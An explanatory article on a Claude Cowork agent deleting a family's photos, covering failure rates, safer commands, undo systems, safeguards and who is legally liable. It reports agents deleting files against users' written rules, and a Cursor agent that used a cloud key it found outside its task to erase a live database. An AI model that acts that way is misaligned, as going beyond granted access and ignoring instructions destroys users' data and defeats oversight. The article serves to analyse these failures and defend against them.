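Suppose an agent destroys something important in one out of 100,000 tasks, and people worldwide give such agents 10 million tasks a day. Both numbers are assumptions. The assumed error rate is about one-sixtieth of the rate at which GPT-6 Astra received severe flags in OpenAI's simulation.

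The expected number of losses is the number of tasks multiplied by the error rate:

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 losses a day

That is 36,500 serious losses a year. If one victim in a hundred posts about it, a new story appears every day, even though 99,999 out of every 100,000 tasks finish without a serious loss. A company can therefore truthfully call the error extremely rare while many people report lost files on its support forum.

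For one person, the risk builds up more slowly. Assume that someone gives the agent five tasks on each of 250 working days, or 1,250 tasks a year. If every task carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one serious loss is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,250 ≈ 1.2%

The result depends heavily on the assumed error rate:

| Assumed error rate | Losses a day in 10 million tasks | One user's chance of a loss in a year |
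|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | About 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | About 1.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | About 0.12% |

A 12% chance of a loss each year would be a good reason to keep an agent away from family photos, but many people would accept 0.12%, especially with a backup. Existing tests are too small to distinguish the lower two rates in the table. At one loss in 100,000 tasks, even OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 tasks would contain about half a loss on average, and more often than not it would contain none. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, a company would need to run about 300,000 realistic tasks without a serious deletion.

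## What would have prevented the loss?

If the agent mistook a full folder for an empty one, as it wrote in its message, then using `rmdir` instead of `rm -rf` would have saved the photos with almost no extra effort, because `rmdir` deletes only empty folders. Denying the agent access to the photo folder would have prevented the deletion whatever its cause. A separate backup would have let the family restore the photos afterward. Most of Anthropic's changes to Cowork since February address other risks.

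### Repairing the script

The invented script from earlier created `Photos`, moved the files there from `photos` and deleted the old folder, although on most Macs both names refer to the same folder. This version is safer:

```
set -e
mkdir Photos
mv -n photos/* Photos/
rm -f photos/.DS_Store
rmdir photos
```

`set -e` makes the shell stop at the first command that reports an error. On a typical Mac disk, `mkdir Photos` fails because the folder already exists, so the script ends with every photo in place. The `-n` option stops `mv` from overwriting a file of the same name. The fourth line removes Finder's hidden `.DS_Store` file, which would otherwise make `rmdir` fail. The last line deletes `photos` only if it is empty.

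`set -e` alone isn't enough, because `mkdir -p` gives no error when a folder already exists. Agents also write commands that hide errors. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex script that begins with `set -e` but ends with `|| true`, so the shell continues even if the last command fails. That was harmless because the last command was a text search, but `|| true` after a `mv` command would hide a failed move.

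The agent could also list the folder with `ls -A photos`, which includes hidden files. It has to do this as a separate step and read the result before it writes the deletion command. If both commands are in one script, it gets the listing only after the folder is gone. The extra step usually takes a few seconds.

The table compares the three repairs for each possible cause of the deletion.

| Possible cause | `set -e` saves the photos | Listing first saves the photos | `rmdir` saves the photos |
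|---|---|---|---|
| Two spellings of one folder name | If `mkdir` or `mv` reports an error | Yes | Yes |
| A failed move | If `mv` reports an error | Yes | Yes |
| A wrong path | If the command that should have changed folders reports an error | If the agent lists the same folder it then deletes | Yes |
| Photos held only in iCloud | No | Yes, if the agent looks at file names and not only sizes | Yes |

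`rmdir` works in every row because the operating system checks the folder at the moment of deletion, whatever the agent believes about it. But it only helps when the agent believes the folder is empty, because an agent that means to delete a full folder has no reason to use `rmdir`. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, Claude was reorganizing folders and deleted years of teaching resources that it should have archived.

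The agent writes its own commands, so a user can't count on getting the safer script. A product could block `rm -rf`, but the agent could still delete files with `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python. Filters based on a command's text contributed to 52 of the 290 reports.

### Trash, previews and narrower approval

If Cowork had moved deleted files to the Trash, Davidov would have found the photos when he looked there. Moving a folder to the Trash on the same disk is almost instant, whatever its size. The main drawback is that the files keep taking up space until the user empties the Trash. Moving deleted files to the Trash also doesn't help when a command overwrites a file.

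Sending deleted files to the Trash is harder when the deletion comes from a shell command. In February, an agent with access only to the desktop couldn't reach the Trash from inside the sandbox, so the Claude app would have had to intercept each deletion on the Mac and move the file to the Trash instead.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent, OPENDEV, with a similar problem. OPENDEV logs a file's contents before each change and can undo the change with one command, but the log covers only changes made through the agent's own file tools. Its developers therefore added a snapshot of the project's files at every step that changes them. OPENDEV stores these snapshots with Git, a program that programmers use to keep successive versions of their code. Code takes up little space, but Git would have to store a second copy of the photos, about 135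 GB by the earlier estimate.

Limiting approval to named files would have prevented the deletion. If Davidov had approved a list of temporary Office files and the app had checked every deletion against it, the app would have found that the first photo wasn't on the list and either blocked the command or asked him again. The drawback is more permission requests, which people tend to approve without reading. But a request such as "Delete 20,000 files in photos?" would be hard to mistake for routine cleanup.

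*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that approving an exact command doesn't show which files it will delete. The app therefore has to check the files themselves.

A preview of the planned changes would have helped only if it was based on the disk's actual contents, since one written by the model could have repeated its mistake about the empty folder. Software could count the files in each folder before the script starts, but a full folder at that point doesn't show that files will be lost, because a successful move also starts with a full folder and empties it before deleting it. It would be more reliable to run the commands without making their effects permanent, then show the user what changed.

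### Research on undoing an agent's changes

Zhong and colleagues built a system that does this, called YoloFS. It is a file system, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files. If an agent deleted a photo folder through it, the following would happen:

1. The agent runs `rm -rf photos`. YoloFS records the deletion but leaves the real files on the disk.
2. The folder disappears from the agent's view, and the agent receives a list of the files that the command changed.
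3. If the agent notices the mistake, it can return to a snapshot from just before the command.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. It accepted the changes in the remaining three, but the original files were safe because the user had not yet approved them.

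YoloFS also added little inconvenience. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with it and 98% without it, and users had to respond an average of 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. In a large programming test, the main delay was the 3.5 seconds YoloFS took to make changes to more than 100,000 files permanent. YoloFS can move or rename a file without copying its contents, so tidying a large photo collection would need little extra space.

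A system like this would probably have saved the Davidovs' photos. The agent noticed the loss by itself, so it would probably have undone the deletion if it could. The photos would also still have been on the Mac's disk, so iCloud would have had no deletion to sync.

The YoloFS tests used projects with only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. After a desktop cleanup that moves thousands of files, a user might accept a long list of changes without reading it. The tests also used automated responses instead of human reviewers, so they don't show how often people would catch a mistake. YoloFS runs only on Linux, and the tests did not include files shared from a Mac.

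APFS, the standard format for Mac disks, can also save snapshots. Cowork could in principle have taken one before starting, but the deleted photos would have kept taking up space until the Mac removed the snapshot. If some photos existed on the Mac only as iCloud placeholders, the snapshot would have contained only the placeholders of those photos.

Restoring a snapshot can destroy work. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested three ways of undoing an agent's edits to small text files. When someone else had edited a file after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased that person's changes. The other two methods avoided this. One restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, and the other merged the two sets of edits and left any overlapping ones for a person to resolve. The Davidovs' safest option would have been to restore only the photo folder, since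 restoring the whole desktop could have erased newer work.

Waghmare and Sufi also set out three conditions for undoing an action completely. A full copy of the earlier state must exist, the person must be able to restore it without anyone else's permission, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Deleted family photos can meet all three if someone saved a copy before the deletion. An email sent by mistake can't meet the third, because the recipient may already have read it.

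Other researchers are working on ways to restore the agent as well as the files. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns both to an earlier state but keeps a record of the failed attempt, so the agent can use that record when it tries again.

### What a user can do

The simplest precaution is to move important files out of a folder before sharing it with the agent. If the photos were on the desktop and Davidov had shared only the desktop, he could have dragged them elsewhere in a few seconds, and the sandbox would have kept the agent from reaching them. But iCloud Drive, from which he later recovered the photos, doesn't normally sync the Pictures folder, so moving them there would have taken them out of iCloud Drive.

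A user can also put the loose files in a new folder and share only that folder. Anthropic recommends a dedicated working folder, and Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* tells users to connect only the folders a task needs. This limits the damage from any kind of mistake, but the agent can organize only the files in the folders it's given.

The user can **share a copy** of the folder for the agent to organize, and keep the original somewhere the agent can't reach. On an APFS disk, a duplicate made in Finder takes up little extra space at first, because the two copies share the same data until one of them changes. The inconvenience is that the user has to check the organized copy before replacing the original. If they delete the original without checking, they can still lose any photos the agent deleted from the copy.

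If the family had used Time Machine and the photos had been fully stored on the Mac, they could have restored the folder from the backup disk. This requires an external disk and time for the first backup. Copying 135 GB at an assumed 100 megabytes per second takes about 23 minutes, though Time Machine may be slower. A backup also protects against theft, disk failure and the user's own mistakes.

The backup has to be outside the shared folder. In another report collected by Zhong and colleagues, Claude Code ran `rm -rf` in a project's main folder and deleted its Git history along with the code. That history included more than 70 saved changes the user had not yet copied to another computer.

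Davidov could have refused the request to delete the temporary Office files and removed those few files himself later. If the app enforced the prompt, refusing might have kept deletion blocked for the photos too.

Making the folder read-only would have stopped the deletion, because the agent could have opened the files but not changed them. It would also have stopped the agent from renaming or sorting the photos. Docker offers this setting for agents that run in its sandboxes, where `rm -rf` fails on a read-only folder. Anthropic documents a similar setting for Cowork, but only for a version of the Claude app that organizations manage centrally.

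### Why is an instruction weaker than a technical limit?

A user can also tell the agent to move files into folders but not to delete anything, including empty folders. This instruction requires no extra software and would probably have prevented the loss, since the agent apparently deleted the folder as part of its cleanup.

A ban on all deletions is safer than "Don't delete my photos" or "Delete only empty folders" because the agent can follow it without knowing what is in each folder. In this case, the agent apparently didn't realize that the folder contained any photos. The instruction should also tell the agent not to overwrite files.

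An instruction only makes the model less likely to write a destructive command. If the model writes one anyway, the shell runs it. A technical limit applies when the command runs, so it works even if the model fails to follow the instruction.

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports, 56 of which involved instructions that the model did not follow. The model ignored the instruction in 38 of these, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the text the model was working from. Some reports fall into both groups. In one case, Claude Code deleted three days of saved work with a command that the user's written rules explicitly prohibited.

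*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes a similar loss, in which another AI agent, OpenClaw, deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta who had told it to wait for her approval. She attributed the deletion to the software losing her instruction when it summarized the conversation.

On 10 February, a few days after Davidov posted his thread, Anthropic began letting users set standing instructions for a folder, which apply whenever Cowork works there. Users no longer have to repeat a rule for every task, but these instructions don't technically restrict what Claude can do. According to Anthropic, Claude can also change a folder's instructions by itself during a session.

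Technical limits can fail too, if they contain a bug or, like Cowork's sandbox, don't cover deletions inside the shared folder.

### How has Cowork changed since February?

The deletion prompt is still the most relevant safeguard against a mistaken deletion. Anthropic now documents it clearly, but doesn't say whether clicking "Allow" covers one file, a folder or the whole task, so there is no way to tell whether the current prompt would have stopped the loss after Davidov approved the Office cleanup.

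**Automatic screening.** Cowork now has a mode called "Automatically approve", in which an automated check reviews most actions before they run and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that this mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The check might stop a mistaken deletion, although Anthropic's examples of what it screens for in Cowork are data theft and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

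According to Anthropic, as of March 2026 the check in Claude Code received the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. This prevents the agent from influencing the check with its explanations, but the check also would not have received a folder listing with 20,000 photos in it. It might still have blocked `rm -rf photos`, because a request to organize a desktop doesn't clearly authorize deleting a folder. But it could also have treated Davidov's approval of the Office cleanup as permission, and most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from this kind of error.

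Blocking more of the dangerous actions also means blocking more of the harmless ones. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions, the first stage of the check blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. A second, more careful stage reduced this to 0.4%, but let through a few more of the dangerous ones.

Anthropic has since begun giving the Claude Code check a list of changed files before a Git command that could discard unsaved work. Giving it the number of files in a folder before `rm -rf` runs would apply the same idea to this kind of loss. Anthropic hasn't said whether Cowork does this.

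The "Skip all approvals" setting turns off the automated check and almost all permission requests, so a mistaken deletion is more likely to go through. It is unclear from Anthropic's current pages whether the deletion prompt still appears in this mode, so relying on that prompt would be unwise.

According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Cowork gained computer use, which lets Claude control the screen, on 23 March, so this feature played no part in the loss of the photos. It adds a new risk, because the deletion prompt doesn't cover it and Claude can use it to change or delete files outside the folders the user has shared. A mistake would be worse if Claude typed `rm -rf` into a terminal window than if it deleted a folder in Finder, which normally moves the folder to the Trash.

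**Running in the cloud.** Since 6 October 2026, new Cowork tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic removed the option to run them only on the user's computer, but tasks started there earlier can continue. Team and Enterprise plans still offer sessions in a virtual machine on the user's computer.

The move mainly protects the user's computer and home network from the code that Claude runs. A mistaken command that affects only files on the server can't damage the originals. But Claude can still change or delete files in a shared folder through the desktop app, so the move doesn't remove the risk that led to the photos' loss. The move could make deletions easier to control, because the app checks permissions each time a task uses a local file. Whether that check would stop a mistaken deletion depends on what the user has already allowed.

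Cloud sessions may also make mistakes harder to notice in time. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* explains that a task can continue after the user closes the computer, but it can reach local files only while the desktop app is open and connected. A user who starts a cleanup, leaves the computer on and checks the result from a phone may not notice a missing folder until much later.

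## Who was responsible?

No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the loss, and Davidov didn't ask Anthropic for compensation in any post the press quoted. On the public evidence, Davidov and Anthropic both contributed to the loss. Davidov gave an agent access to irreplaceable files that had no separate backup. Anthropic sold the agent, which could permanently delete those files, to people it didn't expect to check the agent's commands. Anthropic's share looks larger because it controlled how the agent deleted files and what an approval covered, while Davidov controlled only what he shared and whether he gave approval.

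### The case against Davidov

Anthropic had warned users about losses of this general kind. Its launch announcement said there was "always some chance that Claude might misinterpret your instructions" and asked users to give very clear guidance about deleting files and to take precautions while they learned how Cowork worked. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about Claude Cowork*, from launch week, reports that Anthropic suggested limiting Cowork to a single folder and urged users to keep separate backups.

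The press had also described such losses by then. On 29 January, *Claude Cowork Is a Productivity Test Enterprises May Fail* (Barry, 2026) quoted Brian Madden of the software company Citrix, who had been testing Cowork, as saying that "files get destroyed". According to the article, Cowork also deleted 11 gigabytes of a user's files during a first-impressions video. Davidov may not have seen any of this, but his firm builds AI agents, so he had more reason than most people to expect mistakes.

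He also approved a deletion, but this is the weakest reason to blame him, because he agreed only to delete temporary Office files. If his approval let Cowork delete anything in the folder, Anthropic designed it that way, and nobody has shown that he could have known this from the request.

Anthropic had warned that Claude could delete files if instructed to and that it might misread an instruction, but these warnings don't quite match the loss. By the public accounts, nobody told Claude to delete the photos, and it did not misread its task, which was to organize a desktop. It was apparently wrong about what the disk contained. A user could have given a clear instruction, such as "delete only temporary Office files and empty folders", and lost the photos in the same way.

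The missing backup is harder to excuse. The family could also have lost its only local copy to theft or a broken disk, and following advice about backups doesn't require understanding shell commands. But the computer was his wife's, so it isn't obvious that backing it up was his job. The family also had copies in iCloud and may have thought of those as a backup, as many people do. A missing backup can make a mistake more harmful, but it doesn't change who made the mistake.

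### The case against Anthropic

Anthropic advertised Cowork for the task that went wrong, inviting users in its desktop example to "Grant Cowork access to your cluttered desktop and walk away." The page is undated, and nobody knows whether Davidov saw it, but it is good evidence of how the company presented the task.

The invitation conflicts with the company's own safety advice. On launch day, Anthropic told users on its help page to monitor Claude for suspicious actions, which they can't do after walking away. The desktop example suggests that nervous users start with only their Downloads or Documents folder, but it also encourages people to list file types that are always junk so Cowork can do more "without checking in".

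On the same page, Anthropic promised that Cowork would "ask before deleting anything that looks important". This protects files only if Cowork recognizes them as important. If it mistakes a full folder for an empty one, it could delete the folder without asking, and a user who relied on the promise would lose every photo in it.

In March 2026, Anthropic assured readers on its product page that "consequential decisions remain with the user". Davidov describes making only one decision, about Office files. He says he never had the chance to make the consequential one, whether to delete a folder of photos.

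On launch day, Willison objected that it was unfair for Anthropic to ask people who don't program to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Nothing suggests a prompt injection attack in Davidov's case, but part of the objection still applies, because judging whether `rm -rf photos` is safe also takes knowledge that many Cowork users lack. The objection doesn't apply to the advice about backups. Willison also credited Anthropic with being honest about the risks.

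NDTV quotes Davidov as saying that "Claude Code is not ready to go mainstream." He had used Cowork, so he was presumably referring to the technology that the two products share. One loss can't prove him right, because a product's readiness depends partly on how often it fails, and nobody has published that figure. Readiness also depends on how much harm each failure does, and users could tolerate a much higher error rate if deleted folders went to the Trash.

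Anthropic can answer that it called Cowork a research preview and openly said it was releasing the product early to learn from users. Customers have reason to expect faults in a research preview, but four days after the launch Anthropic opened it to anyone paying $20 a month, and a family can't tell from the word "preview" that Cowork might bypass the Trash when tidying files. Anthropic has a better defense in the sandbox, which almost certainly kept the agent away from everything outside the shared folder.

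### What kind of failure was it?

Software can't pay compensation, so blaming the agent doesn't settle who was responsible. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa expects responsibility to fall on whoever designs an agent's instructions, grants its powers and controls the evidence. That would include Anthropic, which designed the product, and Davidov, who gave it access to the folder.

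The type of failure still matters because it affects what Anthropic should have done differently. The AI Incident Database classifies the case as a "lack of capability or robustness" and as unintentional. On this view, the agent was trying to do what Davidov wanted but got a fact wrong. Software assigned the classification, so it deserves little weight.

The other view is that the agent went beyond its permission. Davidov had approved the deletion of temporary Office files, so the agent should have asked again before deleting a folder, even if the folder had been empty. But tidying a desktop usually includes removing empty folders, as it does in Anthropic's example. Whether the agent had permission to delete an empty folder depends on what Davidov wrote and what the agent asked him, and neither text is public.

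Brinsa describes another deletion that is a clearer breach, because the agent sought access that its task had not given it. In April, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had a login problem while working on a test system at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent found a key to the company's cloud account in a file unrelated to its task and used it to erase the live database. Davidov's agent, as far as anyone knows, used only the access it already had.

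The session record could help decide between the two views:

| Evidence | Would suggest a factual mistake | Would suggest a failure to respect limits |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent wrote before the command | A plan to remove an empty folder | A note that the folder held photos, or that it needed permission |
| Davidov's instruction and approval | Permission for general cleanup | Permission for the Office files only, or a ban on other deletions |
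| Earlier output | No sign that the folder was full | A recent listing of the photos, though the agent might have lost track of it |

Researchers could also repeat the task many times, showing the agent the folder's real contents just before it deletes anything. If the agent then stopped, missing information was the main problem, but if it often deleted the files anyway, accurate information would not be enough to prevent the loss. Without knowing the model version, though, researchers could treat the result only as a rough guide to this case.

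The agent's message suggests that it made a factual mistake, but the message is weak evidence, for the reasons given earlier. An agent can also be both wrong about a folder and too willing to delete it without checking. Neither failure shifts much blame to Davidov, because Anthropic was responsible both for how accurately the model read a disk and for how readily it asked before deleting files.

### The owner of the photos

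The photos and the computer belonged to Davidov's wife, Marina. The AI Incident Database lists her and the family among those harmed. It lists Davidov both as a person harmed and as the one who deployed the system. Only he, among the people in the photos or attached to them, is known to have had a chance to refuse.

It isn't known whether the wife had agreed to let an agent work on her desktop, or had asked her husband to do it. She helps run a firm that uses AI agents, so she may have understood the risk as well as he did. But only the person at the keyboard sees a permission prompt, and on a shared family computer, that person's approval can put everyone's files at risk.

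Nik Kale, an engineer at Cisco, told Barry that users of such tools become accountable for actions they didn't explicitly perform. Marina Davidova was in a worse position, because she stood to lose her photos through an approval she may not have known about. She forgave her husband, which may settle the matter between them, but it doesn't change what Anthropic owed either of them.

### What Anthropic's terms say

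A user's contract with Anthropic puts nearly all the risk on the user. The version in force in February 2026 was Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective from 8 October 2025. It predates Cowork but covers "Actions", meaning things that Claude does on a user's behalf, including manipulating software and processing data. Its main provisions on liability are:

- The user is responsible for all Actions and uses the service at their own risk.
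- The user accepts that Actions may contain errors or not work as intended, and should not rely on them without checking.
- Anthropic excludes liability for damages, including for negligence, as far as the law allows.
- If Anthropic is liable anyway, the most it will pay is $100 or the fees from the previous six months, whichever is greater.

The limit would be $120 for someone who had paid $20 a month throughout, and $1,200 for someone on the $200 plan. Davidov's plan is unknown. The advice to check Claude's work makes sense for a report or a spreadsheet, but checking afterward can't undo a permanent deletion.

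Anthropic states the same principle on its current help page: "You remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude". This rule makes sense when an agent deals with other people, because otherwise a customer could order goods through Claude and then refuse to pay. It is less convincing when the agent's own mistake harms the user, especially since Anthropic says on the same page that users shouldn't expect to check every command.

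Davidov probably couldn't have found better terms elsewhere. Loyal Agents, a project that compared the consumer terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, found that all four implicitly put the risk on the user. Paying for a subscription made little difference.

His wife's legal position is less clear. If Davidov used his own account and she had not accepted the terms, the payment limit would not obviously apply to her, because it covers Anthropic's liability to the user. But the terms also require the user to cover Anthropic's losses from claims connected with their use of the service. Read literally, this means that if she sued Anthropic and won, Anthropic could ask her husband to pay the money back. A court might refuse to enforce that, and the terms state that some jurisdictions don't allow all of these limits.

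Davidov's contract with Anthropic is governed by California law, which offers no obvious precedent. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, reports that it is legally unclear who is liable when an autonomous agent causes harm. Stan was writing about AI models that had broken into other companies' systems. Davidov's case is simpler in one respect, because he had a contract with the company that made the agent.

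### Would European law have treated the loss differently?

The European Union's revised product liability rules fit a case like this well. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. A person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

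Suppose that an agent deletes a family's photos in an EU country, that the new rules cover the product, and that the husband approved the cleanup while his wife owned the photos. Her claim would work roughly like this:

1. She can claim even though she has no contract with the company, because the right belongs to any person who suffers the damage.
2. The loss qualifies if the photos were private. The Directive gives files deleted from a hard drive as an example.
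3. She has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The court considers how the company presented the product and how people could be expected to use it. Warnings alone can't make a defective product safe.
4. If she can make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect is likely.
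5. Her husband's approval doesn't reduce what the company owes her, since he is a third party. If he claimed for a loss of his own, the court could reduce his compensation because of his own fault.
6. The company can't rely on a contract to exclude or limit its liability to her.

The third step would be the hardest. An invitation to walk away while Cowork worked would help her case, but a clear prompt before the deletion would weaken it. She couldn't win just by pointing to later improvements, because the Directive doesn't treat an older version as defective merely because a better one exists. National law may let the company escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but the company would struggle to argue that if it had warned of mistaken deletions at launch.

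Such warnings could also count against a company under its own contract. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, for residents of the European Economic Area and Switzerland, preserves their statutory rights and excludes responsibility only for unforeseeable losses. A company that had warned customers about deletions would have difficulty arguing that one was unforeseeable.

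The Directive doesn't cover data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also used it privately, so it would exclude several of the losses described earlier, such as a photographer's client work and a professor's lecture notes. Losing files also doesn't automatically count as a financial loss if the owner can get them back at no cost. The Davidovs recovered theirs through iCloud, so even under these rules they might have received little or nothing. National law decides whether someone can claim for distress.

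Directive (EU) 2024/2853 does not apply to the Davidovs' case. They lost the photos in February 2026, apparently in California, and the Directive covers only products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date from 9 December in May. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, which left it uncertain whether software was a product.

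Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a product released before the new rules start may still come under them if its maker substantially modifies or updates it afterward. For software without a more specific safety rule, a change counts as substantial only if the maker's first risk assessment didn't foresee it and it adds to or changes the danger. A small bug fix for Cowork wouldn't qualify, but a new way of controlling the user's files might.

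The rules also depend on each country passing its own law. In the summer of 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished doing so, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.
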